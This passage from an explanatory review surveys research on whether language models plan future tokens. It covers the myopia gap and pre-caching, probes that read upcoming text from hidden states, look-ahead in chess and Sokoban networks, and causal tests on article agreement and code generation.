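Rofin and colleagues add a third way for a model to acquire information that doesn't help with the next token, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute something where it is useful, it will also compute it where it isn't. They tested this on a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represents even the squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less well than the others. The researchers traced this to pre-caching and circuit sharing, and found no clear contribution from predicting the next move. So even when a computation at one position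 helps only later tokens, the model may not have learned to do it there because it helps them.

Their last experiment used Gemma 2 2B, an already trained Google model that they could not afford to retrain. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features that mainly affected later predictions were candidates for pre-caching. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead and checked which features the maps relied on. The maps relied less on the pre-caching candidates than on features used to predict the next token.

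Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, which is too strong a claim for the data. Their measure of pre-caching describes only the finished model, not how it was trained. A linear map also favours features that point to particular words, but a model may pre-cache something else, such as the structure of a program. Many of the features with extreme scores did relate to code or other formal text. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat every readable future token as a sign of preparation.

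### Preparing and planning

A model can pre-cache without planning. In the synthetic task, the model computes sines early, from numbers it has already received, and uses them later. The sines carry information about its input, not about anything it is going to write. A large myopia gap therefore shows that a model prepares for later tokens, but not necessarily that it plans them.

A model can also plan without pre-caching. In the "accountant" example, myopic training would still reward the model for working out the noun, because the next token depends on it. Myopic training stops rewarding plans made before the next token depends on them, such as choosing the last word of a sentence that would start the same way whatever that word was.

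This limits a suggestion by Wu, Morris and Levine that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret because everything they compute at a position serves the immediate next token. Such a model should be less able to do hidden work on filler tokens, but it could still choose its next word to fit a later one.

The gap is also an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on earlier preparation, and myopic training raises the loss there by 5, a huge amount. The gap would be only 0.005, which most experimenters would consider negligible. If most of the risk in an answer comes from a few decisions, a small gap is weak evidence about whether the model prepares for them.

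The design can show whether training rewards preparation and what a model loses without it. It cannot show what a deployed model has planned before a particular answer, because it compares two trained models without examining what either represents for a given prompt. No one appears to have repeated the comparison on a model near the size of the current leading ones, which would require training a second version that performs worse.

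### How far ahead the information reaches

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues ask how much a model's hidden states on the prompt have in common with its hidden states at each later token. They trained small models from scratch, most with the same architecture as the smallest version of GPT-3, on tasks that require different amounts of foresight.

Comparing the hidden states directly is impractical, because those for one prompt can contain more than half a million numbers. The researchers trained a separate network to compress them into one of 256 codes, and another to compress the last-layer hidden state at each generated token into one of 64. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. If A is the code for the prompt and B the code for a later token, the mutual information is

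I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ], summed over all pairs of codes.

This is zero if the two codes are independent, and it rises as one code becomes more predictive of the other. The compression discards so much detail that the absolute values mean little, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare values only within one experiment. In tests where the relative strengths of the relationships were known, the method ranked them correctly.

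The first task used strings generated by a formal grammar, a set of rules that repeatedly replace one symbol with two or three others. The mutual information was highest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. A model with 0.3 billion parameters showed the same rapid decline. The researchers take this as a sign of short-range planning, but the decline may be due more to the strings than to the models. The grammar picks its replacements at random, so even a perfect planner could know little about a token ten places away.

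In the second task, the model had to find a path through a graph with two correct routes and one or more decoys that led elsewhere. On the shorter paths, which have two nodes between start and goal, the prompt's hidden states held more information about the second node than the first, so the information did not fade steadily with distance. We would expect this if the model works backwards from the goal.

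For problems the models solved, the researchers also asked whether the prompt's hidden states held information about the correct route that the model did not take. They divided the amount of this information by the amount about a decoy, which appears in the prompt just as often but does not reach the goal. A ratio above 1 means the model distinguishes the unused solution from a dead end.

| Path length | Training | Paths solved | Unused route ÷ decoy |
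|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next-token | 92% | 7.60 |
| 4 nodes | Multi-token | 88% | 6.29 |
| 6 nodes | Next-token | 60% | 1.45 |
| 6 nodes | Multi-token | 85% | 1.82 |

The 92% accuracy shows that ordinary next-token training can teach a short path search, although it did not on the path-star graphs in the previous section. The 60% on the longer problems is weaker evidence, because those problems have two correct routes and one decoy. A model that chose among the three at random and followed its choice without error would succeed 67% of the time. Training on several future tokens at once raised accuracy well above 67%, but it made no consistent difference across the experiments.

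The decoy control rules out the possibility that the hidden states merely list the nodes in the prompt, but it doesn't rule out a simpler process than comparing two complete routes. Every correct route ends with a node next to the goal, and no decoy does, so a model that only marked the goal's neighbours would also hold more information about the unused route than about the decoy. This effect would be weaker on longer paths, where the goal's neighbour is one of four intermediate nodes instead of one of two, and the measured ratios are much lower there.

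Mutual information also cannot show that a model uses what it stores. The researchers did not change any hidden states to see whether the path would also change.

### Chess and Sokoban

Networks trained to play games provide better evidence that look-ahead can be learned. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, with the engine's search switched off. The experiments used puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Patching the square where a piece would land two moves later, counting each side's turn as a move, cut the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven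 moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) read a Sokoban-playing network's planned route from its hidden states and then edited that route. The network followed a longer route the researchers had chosen in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when they added random vectors. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network of this kind extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cuts back those that run into obstacles.

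This may not carry over to text, for several reasons. The chess network processes the whole board at once, with attention running in every direction, and doesn't generate one token after another. It was also trained to predict moves based on the results of a search program, so those moves already reflected look-ahead. The Sokoban network learned from rewards for its own play, and it can refine a plan over several rounds of computation before it moves. Both games have fixed rules that determine what each move does, whereas a sentence can continue in many ways.

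Even in chess, a network may find the right move and not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the correct move but its final output was a different one. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers favoured safer-looking moves over sacrifices and attacks. Steering the network away from this bias made it play the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

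## Probing: what can be read from a model before it writes

Researchers who study planning in games can list every legal move and check what a network does next. They can't do this with text, so most studies of planning in language have started with probes, which test what a model's hidden states contain about text it hasn't written yet, from the next few words to the length and correctness of a whole answer. Probes have found a good deal of this information, but someone could have guessed much of it from the prompt, and probing alone can't show whether the model has a plan or is just making a good guess.

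### A few tokens ahead

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much information a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, contains about the tokens after the next one. For example, the next token after "Madison Square Garden is located in" is "New", and the question is whether the hidden state at "in" also contains information about "York".

One method used a linear map to predict the later token from the hidden state. In another, the researchers copied the hidden state into a second run of the model with an unrelated prompt and checked whether that run also produced "New York". The best version replaced the words of the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained for this task.

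At the best layer, near the middle of the network, the trained prompt correctly predicted the token after next about 48% of the time. A baseline that used only how often pairs of tokens occur together reached 20.1%. The trained prompt was right 95% of the time when the model's confidence in its next token was above 90%, and 26% of the time when that confidence was below 30%.

The 48% figure overstates what can be read from the hidden state alone. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are easier than average. Their decoder also received the true tokens in between, so it already had "New" when it had to predict "York". The linear maps, which received only the hidden state, were right about a quarter of the time at the middle layer. The tests covered at most three tokens past the next one.

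Ma and Rui probed further ahead as a control for their work on rhyme. They took 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and had models from three families continue them. They trained linear probes to predict the token k places ahead, counting a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at k = 8 the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that used only token frequencies. Probes at the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, by contrast, predicted the rhyming word far better at about the same distance. Ma and Rui conclude that models do not routinely hold this kind of information about ordinary text.

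The test used about 21,000 tokens, so a small sample doesn't explain the result, but the result concerns only one kind of probe. Each probe had to learn hundreds of millions of weights from roughly 100,000 tokens, and more training data might have revealed something. Predicting the exact word is also a demanding test, because a hidden state could contain the information that a sentence about banks is coming without determining its eighth word.

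### The next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for this looser kind of information. They had Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, write roughly a million texts, and took its hidden states at the blank line between paragraphs. They then tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from those states alone.

They did this in two ways. In the first, they copied the states into a fresh run of the model whose prompt was only a blank line, and let it write. In the second, they trained a linear map from the states to the vector that SONAR, a separate program, uses to represent a passage, and had SONAR turn the vector back into words. They then used a similarity measure and another language model to compare each reconstruction with the original paragraph.

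| Starting point | Similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank line only | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Hidden states, copied | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Hidden states, linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| First five tokens of the original | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Measured by similarity, the hidden states were about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. The linear map usually recovered the subject but almost never the details. Copying missed the subject more often but preserved more details when it worked.

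The results were weaker for whole answers. The researchers trained a linear map from the hidden states at the end of the prompt to an outline of the full text. The outlines matched the true subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal details with the original.

Pochinkov and colleagues count any readable information about future text as planning at that scale. But their prompts asked for pieces with a given title and list of topics, and only the full-context run in the last row of the table included that request. Someone who had read only the title could probably name the general subject of most paragraphs, so the scores mix information about the coming paragraph with a summary of the request, in unknown proportions.

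Another of their experiments shows when the information becomes readable. Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture. Reconstructions from the tokens just before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. The researchers describe the model as relatively myopic, forming its plan for a paragraph only when it reaches that paragraph.

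A simpler possible explanation is that the model had no use for a copy of the second topic until it finished the first paragraph. The prompt in a related experiment named both topics at the outset, and if this one did too, the model could access the second topic through attention the whole time. Pochinkov and colleagues also acknowledge that a plan could be spread over many tokens, in which case a method that examines one position would miss it.

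### Six properties of a whole answer

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim. It tests whether six properties of a complete answer can be read from the hidden states at the end of the prompt.

| Property | What the probe predicts | Main dataset | Dataset for the transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Number of tokens | UltraChat | AlpacaEval |
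| Reasoning steps | Number of steps in a maths solution | GSM8K | MATH |
| Character choice | Which of four animals enters a story | TinyStories | ROCStories |
| Multiple-choice answer | Which of the options the model picks after a short explanation | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA |
| Answer confidence | Whether the answer is correct | MedMCQA | ARC-Challenge |
| Factual consistency | Whether the model's verdict on a statement is true | CREAK | FEVER |

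"Answer confidence" is a misleading name, since the probe predicts whether the model is right and not how sure it is.

For each prompt, the researchers saved the hidden states, let the model write its answer by greedy decoding and labelled the result. They then trained small networks with one hidden layer as probes. They studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each had a base version, trained only to predict text, and a tuned version, trained further to follow instructions.

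For length and reasoning steps, Dong and colleagues report the Spearman correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 1 if the probe ranks all answers correctly and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one. In the table, "transfer" means they trained the probe on the main dataset and tested it on the other.

| Model | Length | Length, transfer | Steps | Steps, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
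| Mistral-7B, tuned | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B, tuned | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B, base | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

These correlations are strong within a dataset, and much of that strength remains when the probes are tested on another, so the probes learned more than the quirks of one set of prompts.

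The paper shows results for the other four properties only as bars in a chart, without numerical scores, and describes them as above chance on both datasets. Chance is 25% for the animal, 20% for the multiple-choice answer and 50% for the last two properties. Those last two bear most directly on safety, but "above 50%" doesn't show how accurate the probes were. *No Answer Needed* found that a linear probe could predict correct answers on several knowledge datasets but failed on mathematical reasoning, so success on one kind of question doesn't guarantee success on another.

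The probes for correctness and factual consistency needed only about eight hidden units to reach their best performance, and they did almost equally well at every layer except the first few. A model is unlikely to have finished answering a medical question that early. A simpler explanation is that the probes may be detecting how hard the question is. The animal and the multiple-choice answer were easiest to read in later layers, which is closer to what we would expect if the model had to work something out first.

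The datasets also include hidden states from partway through the answers, several tokens before the animal or the chosen option appeared. The published scores do not separate these from hidden states taken before the answer began, so some of the accuracy may come from text the model had already written.

Across ten tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes predicted length and animal more accurately for larger models within each family. Size did not predict accuracy across families.

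### Halfway through the answer

Dong and colleagues also used their probes at regular intervals during the answer to predict the animal and whether medical answers would be correct. The probes' accuracy was high at the start, dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end. The researchers suggest that a model begins with an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and finally has enough context for the outcome to become clear.

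The dip could occur without any plan fading. If attention can still fetch "fox" from the end of the prompt, a position in the middle of the story doesn't need to store its own copy. The recovery could also occur without a plan, because by then the story may have mentioned a bushy tail.

The multiple-choice task has a similar weakness, because its questions are about everyday knowledge, such as where to put grapes before paying for them, and a model can probably settle on an answer while it reads the question. Results differ on harder problems. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu et al., 2026) probed models as they reasoned in writing and found that their hidden states did not reliably encode the final answer far in advance. On problems with several parts, the answer became readable only after the model had done the relevant computation.

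Dong and colleagues then compared the probes with the models' own estimates. In separate runs, they asked the models to predict how many tokens their answer would take, or which animal they would choose. Base models did about as well as random guessing, or worse. Tuned models did slightly better, but still far worse than the probes. The researchers conclude that the hidden states hold more planning information than the models can express.

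But the comparison was uneven, because the probe learned from many examples labelled with the true outcome, while the model got only an instruction or a handful of examples. Ordinary training also doesn't teach a model to predict how many tokens it will write. Still, the comparison shows that asking a model what it is about to write is a poor substitute for a probe, at least for models of this size.

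### Why tuned models are easier to predict

Developers commonly tune a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards it for answers that people prefer. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) repeated the linear-map experiment from *Future Lens* on Llama 2 7B before and after RLHF. They used the hidden states at layer 28 of 32 to predict tokens one, two and three places after the next. The predictions were more accurate for the tuned model's text than for the base model's.

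Their explanation is that the tuned model's text is more predictable. When the tuned model continues its own writing, it gives the most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base model. This difference compounds over several tokens. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the model follows its most probable path for four tokens in a row 66% of the time (0.9⁴). At 0.7, it does so 24% of the time. A probe that can predict only the most probable path will therefore do much better on the tuned model, even if neither model's hidden states contain a plan.

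Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts and found that the tuned model reused long phrases, often in the same order, with more varied text between them. On average, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of the answers to a prompt. The base model's answers had no such shared structure, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both models used similarly varied wording. They call the recurring phrases "implicit blueprints" and argue that a system has to make its own future predictable before it can plan for it.

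That argument makes predictability a condition for planning, not evidence of it. A model could reach the same phrases in the same order because each stretch of text makes the next one likely, much as a person can start reciting a familiar prayer without having the last line in mind. One of the paper's results suggests this: the base model's hidden states predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's states predicted the base model's. The tuned text seems to be easier to predict, whichever model's hidden states are used.

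The advantage of tuned models also depends on the property. In Dong and colleagues' table, the correlation for length is 0.19 to 0.43 higher in tuned models than in base models, but there is little consistent difference for reasoning steps. These results may not come from tuning alone, because the base models received different prompts with worked examples.

### What the prompt gives away

A prompt-only baseline shows how much of a probe's accuracy can be matched without access to the model. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 requests, half of them harmful. The model refuses 480 of the harmful requests and mistakenly refuses 20 of the harmless ones. In 970 cases, a probe on the last prompt token correctly predicts whether the model will refuse. A coin toss would get about 500 right, so the probe may seem to detect a decision the model has already made, but this comparison doesn't show how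 much of the probe's accuracy could be achieved from the prompt alone.

Now take a program that reads only the prompt and predicts a refusal whenever the request is harmful. It is right about the 480 harmful requests that the model refuses and the 480 harmless ones that it answers, or 960 in all. The probe's advantage is ten cases out of 1,000. Put as a share of the errors that the baseline leaves, the gain is

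(970 − 960) / (1,000 − 960) = 25%.

The 40 cases in which the model departed from what the prompt suggested are the informative ones, because the baseline gets all of them wrong. If the probe gets many of them right, it has detected something about how this model responds. The explanation may still be superficial. A model might refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" because of the word "kill", and a slightly better program that sees only the prompt could learn that too. A fair baseline should therefore be trained on the same labels as the probe, not just apply a fixed rule.

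Dong and colleagues compare their classification probes with random guessing. They also take steps to keep the next token from revealing the outcome. For example, if a model has to answer yes or no in either French or English, a probe could predict "oui" or "yes" from the language of the first token without any foresight. To prevent such shortcuts, they had the models give an analysis before the answer and excluded stories that named the animal in the first two words. The prompt can still reveal the outcome.

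A probe might predict features of an answer from clues in the question. A question about the importance of the oceans usually gets a longer answer than one about a date, and a maths problem with six quantities needs more steps than one with two. For an easy multiple-choice question, a second model could predict the first model's choice by answering correctly. Testing the probe on another dataset does not remove these clues, because longer problems tend to need more steps in both datasets.

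A probe's narrow lead over a baseline doesn't rule out a plan, either. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a Sokoban network's moves up to ten steps ahead, and gave baseline probes the picture of the board instead of the network's internal state. The network's state gave better predictions, but not by a large margin. Yet the researchers could redirect the network's route in most levels by editing its plan, which showed that the plan mattered more than the probe results suggested. They explain the small margin by saying that the plan often contains several paths, and the probe can't identify which one the network will take.

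### The fox that stayed

The animal is probably the hardest of Dong and colleagues' six properties to guess from the prompt. A first sentence about a father and daughter polishing a car suggests no particular animal, so "fox" seems a good candidate for a plan if the probe finds it there. Hanna and Ameisen chose this property for their story experiment, in which probing and patching gave conflicting results.

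The replication used the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and kept only examples with the four most common animals, which usually left at least 600 per model. F1 scores for Llama-3 8B were 0.6 to 0.7, matching the original findings. Qwen-3 8B and 32B scored close to 0.6, and the other Qwen-3 models tested scored below 0.5.

Swapping in the last token's hidden states from a prompt that had led to a different animal produced that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, even though the swap also determined the first word of the continuation. The original animal still appeared in more than 70% of cases. The swap worked better in Llama-3 8B than in the Qwen-3 models, but it still failed most of the time.

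Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features may determine the animal, and that their test would show a strong effect only if it changed all of them. The patch replaced every layer at the last token, so any features it missed must have been at other positions. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had already selected a fox at the end of the story's first sentence, several tokens before the patch, or had selected no animal and worked out a suitable one from the unchanged prompt when it reached the place for one.

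They still think a plan is unlikely, because of the sentences the model wrote. In one, "a small, curious fox" darts into the garage. Those adjectives could also describe a kitten, and nothing else before the word "fox" points to a fox in particular. So even if the model's hidden states did represent the animal from the start, there is no sign that the model chose the earlier words to suit it, as backward planning requires. Dong and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work.

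### Forecasts without plans

A probe can be useful even if it doesn't detect a plan. Dong and colleagues suggest using probes before the model writes, both to warn of likely errors, so that the software can look up more information first, and to check the answer against safety rules. These uses depend only on whether the forecast is right. A warning that the model will probably get a hard question wrong helps the user whether the probe detected the model's plans or the difficulty of the question.

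Probing a model before it writes is less informative when the harm depends on a choice that the prompt leaves open. Suppose a model is asked for a script to free up disk space, and in one out of ten sampled runs it picks a design that deletes needed files. Its hidden states at the end of the prompt are identical in all ten runs, so even the best possible probe at that point can report only a 10% risk. It cannot identify which run will produce the harmful script until the model has begun to write and the runs have diverged.

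## Causal tests on grammar and code: planning a few tokens ahead

Swapping hidden states did little to change the fox in a story, but none of the earlier words had to suit a fox. Grammar gives a cleaner test, because an article or a verb often has to agree with a word the model has not written yet. Hanna and Ameisen used such cases in their main experiments on Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models. They traced feature circuits in five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tested only the behaviour of the 32-billion-parameter model, which had no transcoders.

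### Three agreement tasks

Each prompt leads towards one particular content word, and the word just before it has two possible forms.

| Task | End of the prompt | Expected continuation | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is" | an accountant | 353 with "a", 105 with "an" |
| is/are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | is 1 | about 80 with "is", 280 with "are" |
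| el/la | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" | el pulpo (the octopus) | 223 with "el", 188 with "la" |

The is/are items combine 36 pairs of numbers with ten animals, and only eight of those pairs differ by one. In the other two tasks, the researchers put a completed example before each prompt, because without one the models tended not to continue with an article.

Overall accuracy would be misleading here, because a model that always wrote "a" would get 77% of the a/an items right without predicting the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall for each form separately. Recall of "an", for example, is the share of items needing "an" on which the model writes it. Recall of "a" was above 0.8 in every model. The two smallest models never wrote "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and recall of "an" exceeded 0.8 only in the models with 14 billion parameters or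 more. Results on the is/are task were similar. Every model could produce "are", but the models below 8B did badly on "is", while the larger ones made no mistakes.

### "There are 1 dog"

To check whether the small models could subtract, Hanna and Ameisen supplied either the right verb or the wrong one and let the models write the number. Every model gave the right number every time after the right verb, and the small models still did so almost every time after the wrong one, which produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". The small models could therefore work out the number when they reached it, but they did not use it one token earlier to choose the verb.

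The 14B and 32B models choose the correct verb on their own, but a wrong verb already in the text led them into false answers more easily than it did the models that plan less well. Given "is" when the answer was 3, for example, they tended to write 1, and their accuracy fell sharply. Hanna and Ameisen point to a greater sensitivity to agreement but are otherwise unsure why this happens.

The effect was weaker on the a/an task. Even the best models wrote the expected noun after the wrong article in only 30% to 40% of cases, though this is still far above chance.

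### From "financial records" to "an"

In Qwen-3 14B, the circuit for the accountant sentence starts from the words about handling financial records. At the final "is", these activate features for accounting and accountants, which activate others that promote "acc", the beginning of "accountant". Both groups feed into features that raise the probability of "an". The accountant features also appear to respond when the word occurs in a text, so the model doesn't seem to have special features for words it has yet to write.

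Reading circuits by hand is slow, and researchers can label features as what they hope to find, so Hanna and Ameisen also wrote a rule for finding planning features automatically. A feature qualifies if it is active at the last token of the prompt and either promotes the planned word (or the start of it) or has that word in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most.

On items that needed "an", these features carried a larger share of the circuit's total influence when the model got the article right than when it got it wrong, though the share was never large. Most of the circuit probably promotes articles in general, making both "a" and "an" more likely.

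### Removing and boosting the accountant

The researchers then changed the planning features' activations directly, setting them to zero when a model had chosen the right article and multiplying them by five when it had chosen the wrong one. On items that needed "an", zeroing the activations made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely.

Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they already had the later part of the circuit. These models had far fewer planning features active on the "an" items they got wrong than on those they got right. The two smallest models seldom had any active, and the 14B model had many whether it got the item right or wrong.

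Neither intervention had much effect on items that needed "a". "A" is much more common than "an", so a model can write it by default without representing the noun that follows. It needs to represent the noun only when the correct article is "an". The evidence for planning in this task therefore comes from the 105 items with "an". In the is/are task, it comes from the items with "is", although that may be partly because the transcoders contain more features for the number 1 than for larger numbers.

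As a control, Hanna and Ameisen picked the same number of features at random from those active at the same token. Zeroing these features occasionally did some harm. Boosting them didn't help, so a large disturbance at that position is not enough to produce "an".

There is a duller way in which the accountant features could have their effect. A feature adds a vector v to the hidden state, and the model scores each token by multiplying the final hidden state by a vector u that belongs to that token. Leaving out a final rescaling, the feature directly changes the lead of "an" over "a" by

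(u_an − u_a) · v.

If v happened to point towards u_an, boosting the "accountant" feature would directly make "an" more likely, and the model would only have learned that "an" goes with talk of accountants. To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that only the direct effect remained. Zeroing the feature then did less damage, and boosting it hurt as often as it helped. So most of the effect must pass through later features, such as those that promote "an".

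Hanna and Ameisen also boosted the same features in the middle of unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" in front of it. They take this as more evidence against a direct link. It also suggests that the accountant feature leads to "an" mainly where the sentence already calls for an article.

### Spanish and Chinese

The el/la results were weak. Recall of "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6, even though the two genders were nearly balanced in the data. Zeroing and boosting planning features had little effect, mostly because there were few of them. The ones the researchers did find responded to the English word, which has no gender. The researchers suspect that Qwen-3's Spanish isn't good enough.

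Kim and Lee had more success with French and Italian in models built for those languages. Steering the hidden state before the article changed the article's form in 75% of the French cases and 66% of the Italian ones. But these forms depend on the next word's sound (French "l'" comes before a vowel), so the result is weak evidence about whether a model can plan for gender.

Qwen-3 is much better at Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the noun after it, a bit like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences with measure words and replaced the planning features of one sentence with those of another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% of cases in the smallest model, rising to 52% as the models grew. The effect was about half as large when only the direct route was open. A good part of it may therefore be mere association, which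 makes sense if measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. These results are tentative because the test used only ten sentences.

### Is "an accountant" just one long word?

A model that splits "Colosseum" into four tokens writes the first one as part of writing the whole word, and nobody would call that planning. If training has fused "an accountant" into a single unit in the same way, then "an" is only the first piece of that unit, and the accountant circuit is more like spelling a word than planning ahead.

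Hanna and Ameisen reply that models do the same with "is 1" in "there is 1 dog left", which is a much less plausible unit. This supports their case but doesn't settle it, because "there is 1" is a common phrase that a model could have learned as a whole.

Kim and Lee's experiments better address the objection that models rely on memorised phrases, because they used made-up tokens that the models had never seen. Kim and Lee created 500 of these tokens, with vectors that resembled those of real words but matched none of them, and asked models to translate a Chinese sentence that contained one. They then varied each vector along a single direction, which separates words that begin with a vowel sound from words that don't. This made the models switch from "a" to "an" for most of the tokens.

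The direction tracks sound. Kim and Lee fitted it only on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", yet it correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, including "hour" and "university". But the made-up word is already in the prompt when the model chooses the article, so this experiment tests whether the model applies the a/an rule, not whether it plans ahead.

To test for foresight, Kim and Lee used sentences from Wikipedia. They trained a linear map to predict the word after an article from the hidden state just before the article. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the right word was among the map's top five about 90% of the time at the best layer, well above the rate at randomly chosen positions. They then used the map in reverse to find the direction in the earlier hidden state that corresponds to a vowel sound in the coming word, and set the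 state's value along that direction to one typical of the other article. This flipped the article in roughly 84% to 90% of cases, and in 86% of cases in Llama-3.3 70B.

These rates are inflated because Kim and Lee kept only sentences where the model had already predicted both the article and the next word correctly. The steering also works only in the last layers, where it may change the choice of article directly rather than through the predicted noun. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their method doesn't identify what computation the model uses. Still, together with the results on made-up tokens, their findings make it hard to explain the choice of "an" as recall of stored phrases.

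The choice of sentences probably explains much of why models of this size succeed when Qwen-3 1.7B never wrote "an". Kim and Lee used cases that the small models got right, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's prompts required the model to work out a noun from its definition. Maar and colleagues also report implicit planning in rhymes and answers to questions, in models with one billion parameters or more. There may be no single size at which planning begins, since a model can only plan for a word it can find early enough.

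### A later "1" in a line of code

In the agreement tasks, the researchers knew in advance where a plan would have to be, but in a computer program a plan could begin at any token and concern any later one. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) searched for plans as Gemma 2 2B wrote short Python functions. They took their features from sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct an MLP's output from that same output, whereas transcoders predict it from the MLP's input.

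Suppose the model is about to write the token at position n, and the token y will appear at a later position m. A feature with vector v counts as a plan for y if it meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** y is among the tokens that v promotes most (the ten highest, in the examples they describe).
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting a multiple of v at an earlier position changes the token at n, changes at least one token between n and m, and removes y from the output.

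If a feature encodes y but influences the text only at the moment before y appears, Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation.

Testing every feature at every position of a 100-token prompt would take more than 40 million trials, so the pipeline first looks for a smaller set, usually 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position, that is enough to recover at least 60% of the model's prediction for the next token. From this set, it keeps the combinations that encode some later token and groups them by position and target. It then tests each group by suppressing it as a whole. For the groups that pass this test, it works backwards to find the earliest position where the plan seems to exist.

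In one task, the model had to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the second value in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the second value has the index 1. Gemma wrote

return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])

After "sorted(marks", the model wrote a comma, which is needed only if a sorting rule follows. It could instead have closed the bracket, and the line would have been valid code that sorted the list by subject. Nainani and colleagues found that a feature at the word "sorted" already promoted "1", which comes eight tokens after the comma. When they suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket, never wrote "1", and failed the task's tests.

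This looks a lot like backward planning, where the model chooses a punctuation mark because of a digit that comes later. But the request is to sort by the "second value", so the feature may represent that instruction rather than the later digit. If so, suppressing it is closer to deleting part of the request.

The criteria are also looser than Hanna and Ameisen's definition. They require that the words before y change, but not that the original words suited y better than others would. An intervention that makes the program continue in some unrelated way will also pass, as long as y doesn't appear there. Nainani and colleagues report no control with random features, which would show how often this happens.

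Another of their examples suggests that it does happen. The task was to write a function "to find the nth tetrahedral number", which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The pipeline traced a plan for the "2" in this formula back to the word "find" in the request. But "tetrahedral" comes after "find", and a hidden state can't use information from later tokens. The feature at "find" therefore could not have been a plan for this formula, yet suppressing it made the model write a different, incorrect function.

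### Thirteen plans in sixty tasks

Nainani and colleagues ran the pipeline on 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma solves, all from a standard set of basic programming problems. The pipeline classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Among these, the model switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks and even from one token to the next, and the researchers found no clear rule for when it did each.

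The other 36 tasks got neither label, partly because of cases that the researchers marked "can't say". In one of them, the supposed target was the word "for", which was already in the prompt, so the feature might only have been tracking the earlier occurrence. In others, suppression turned the output into nonsense, such as an endless run of "the", so the target token's disappearance was not evidence for or against a plan. Because so many tasks were unlabelled, 13 out of 60 is not an estimate of how often the model plans.

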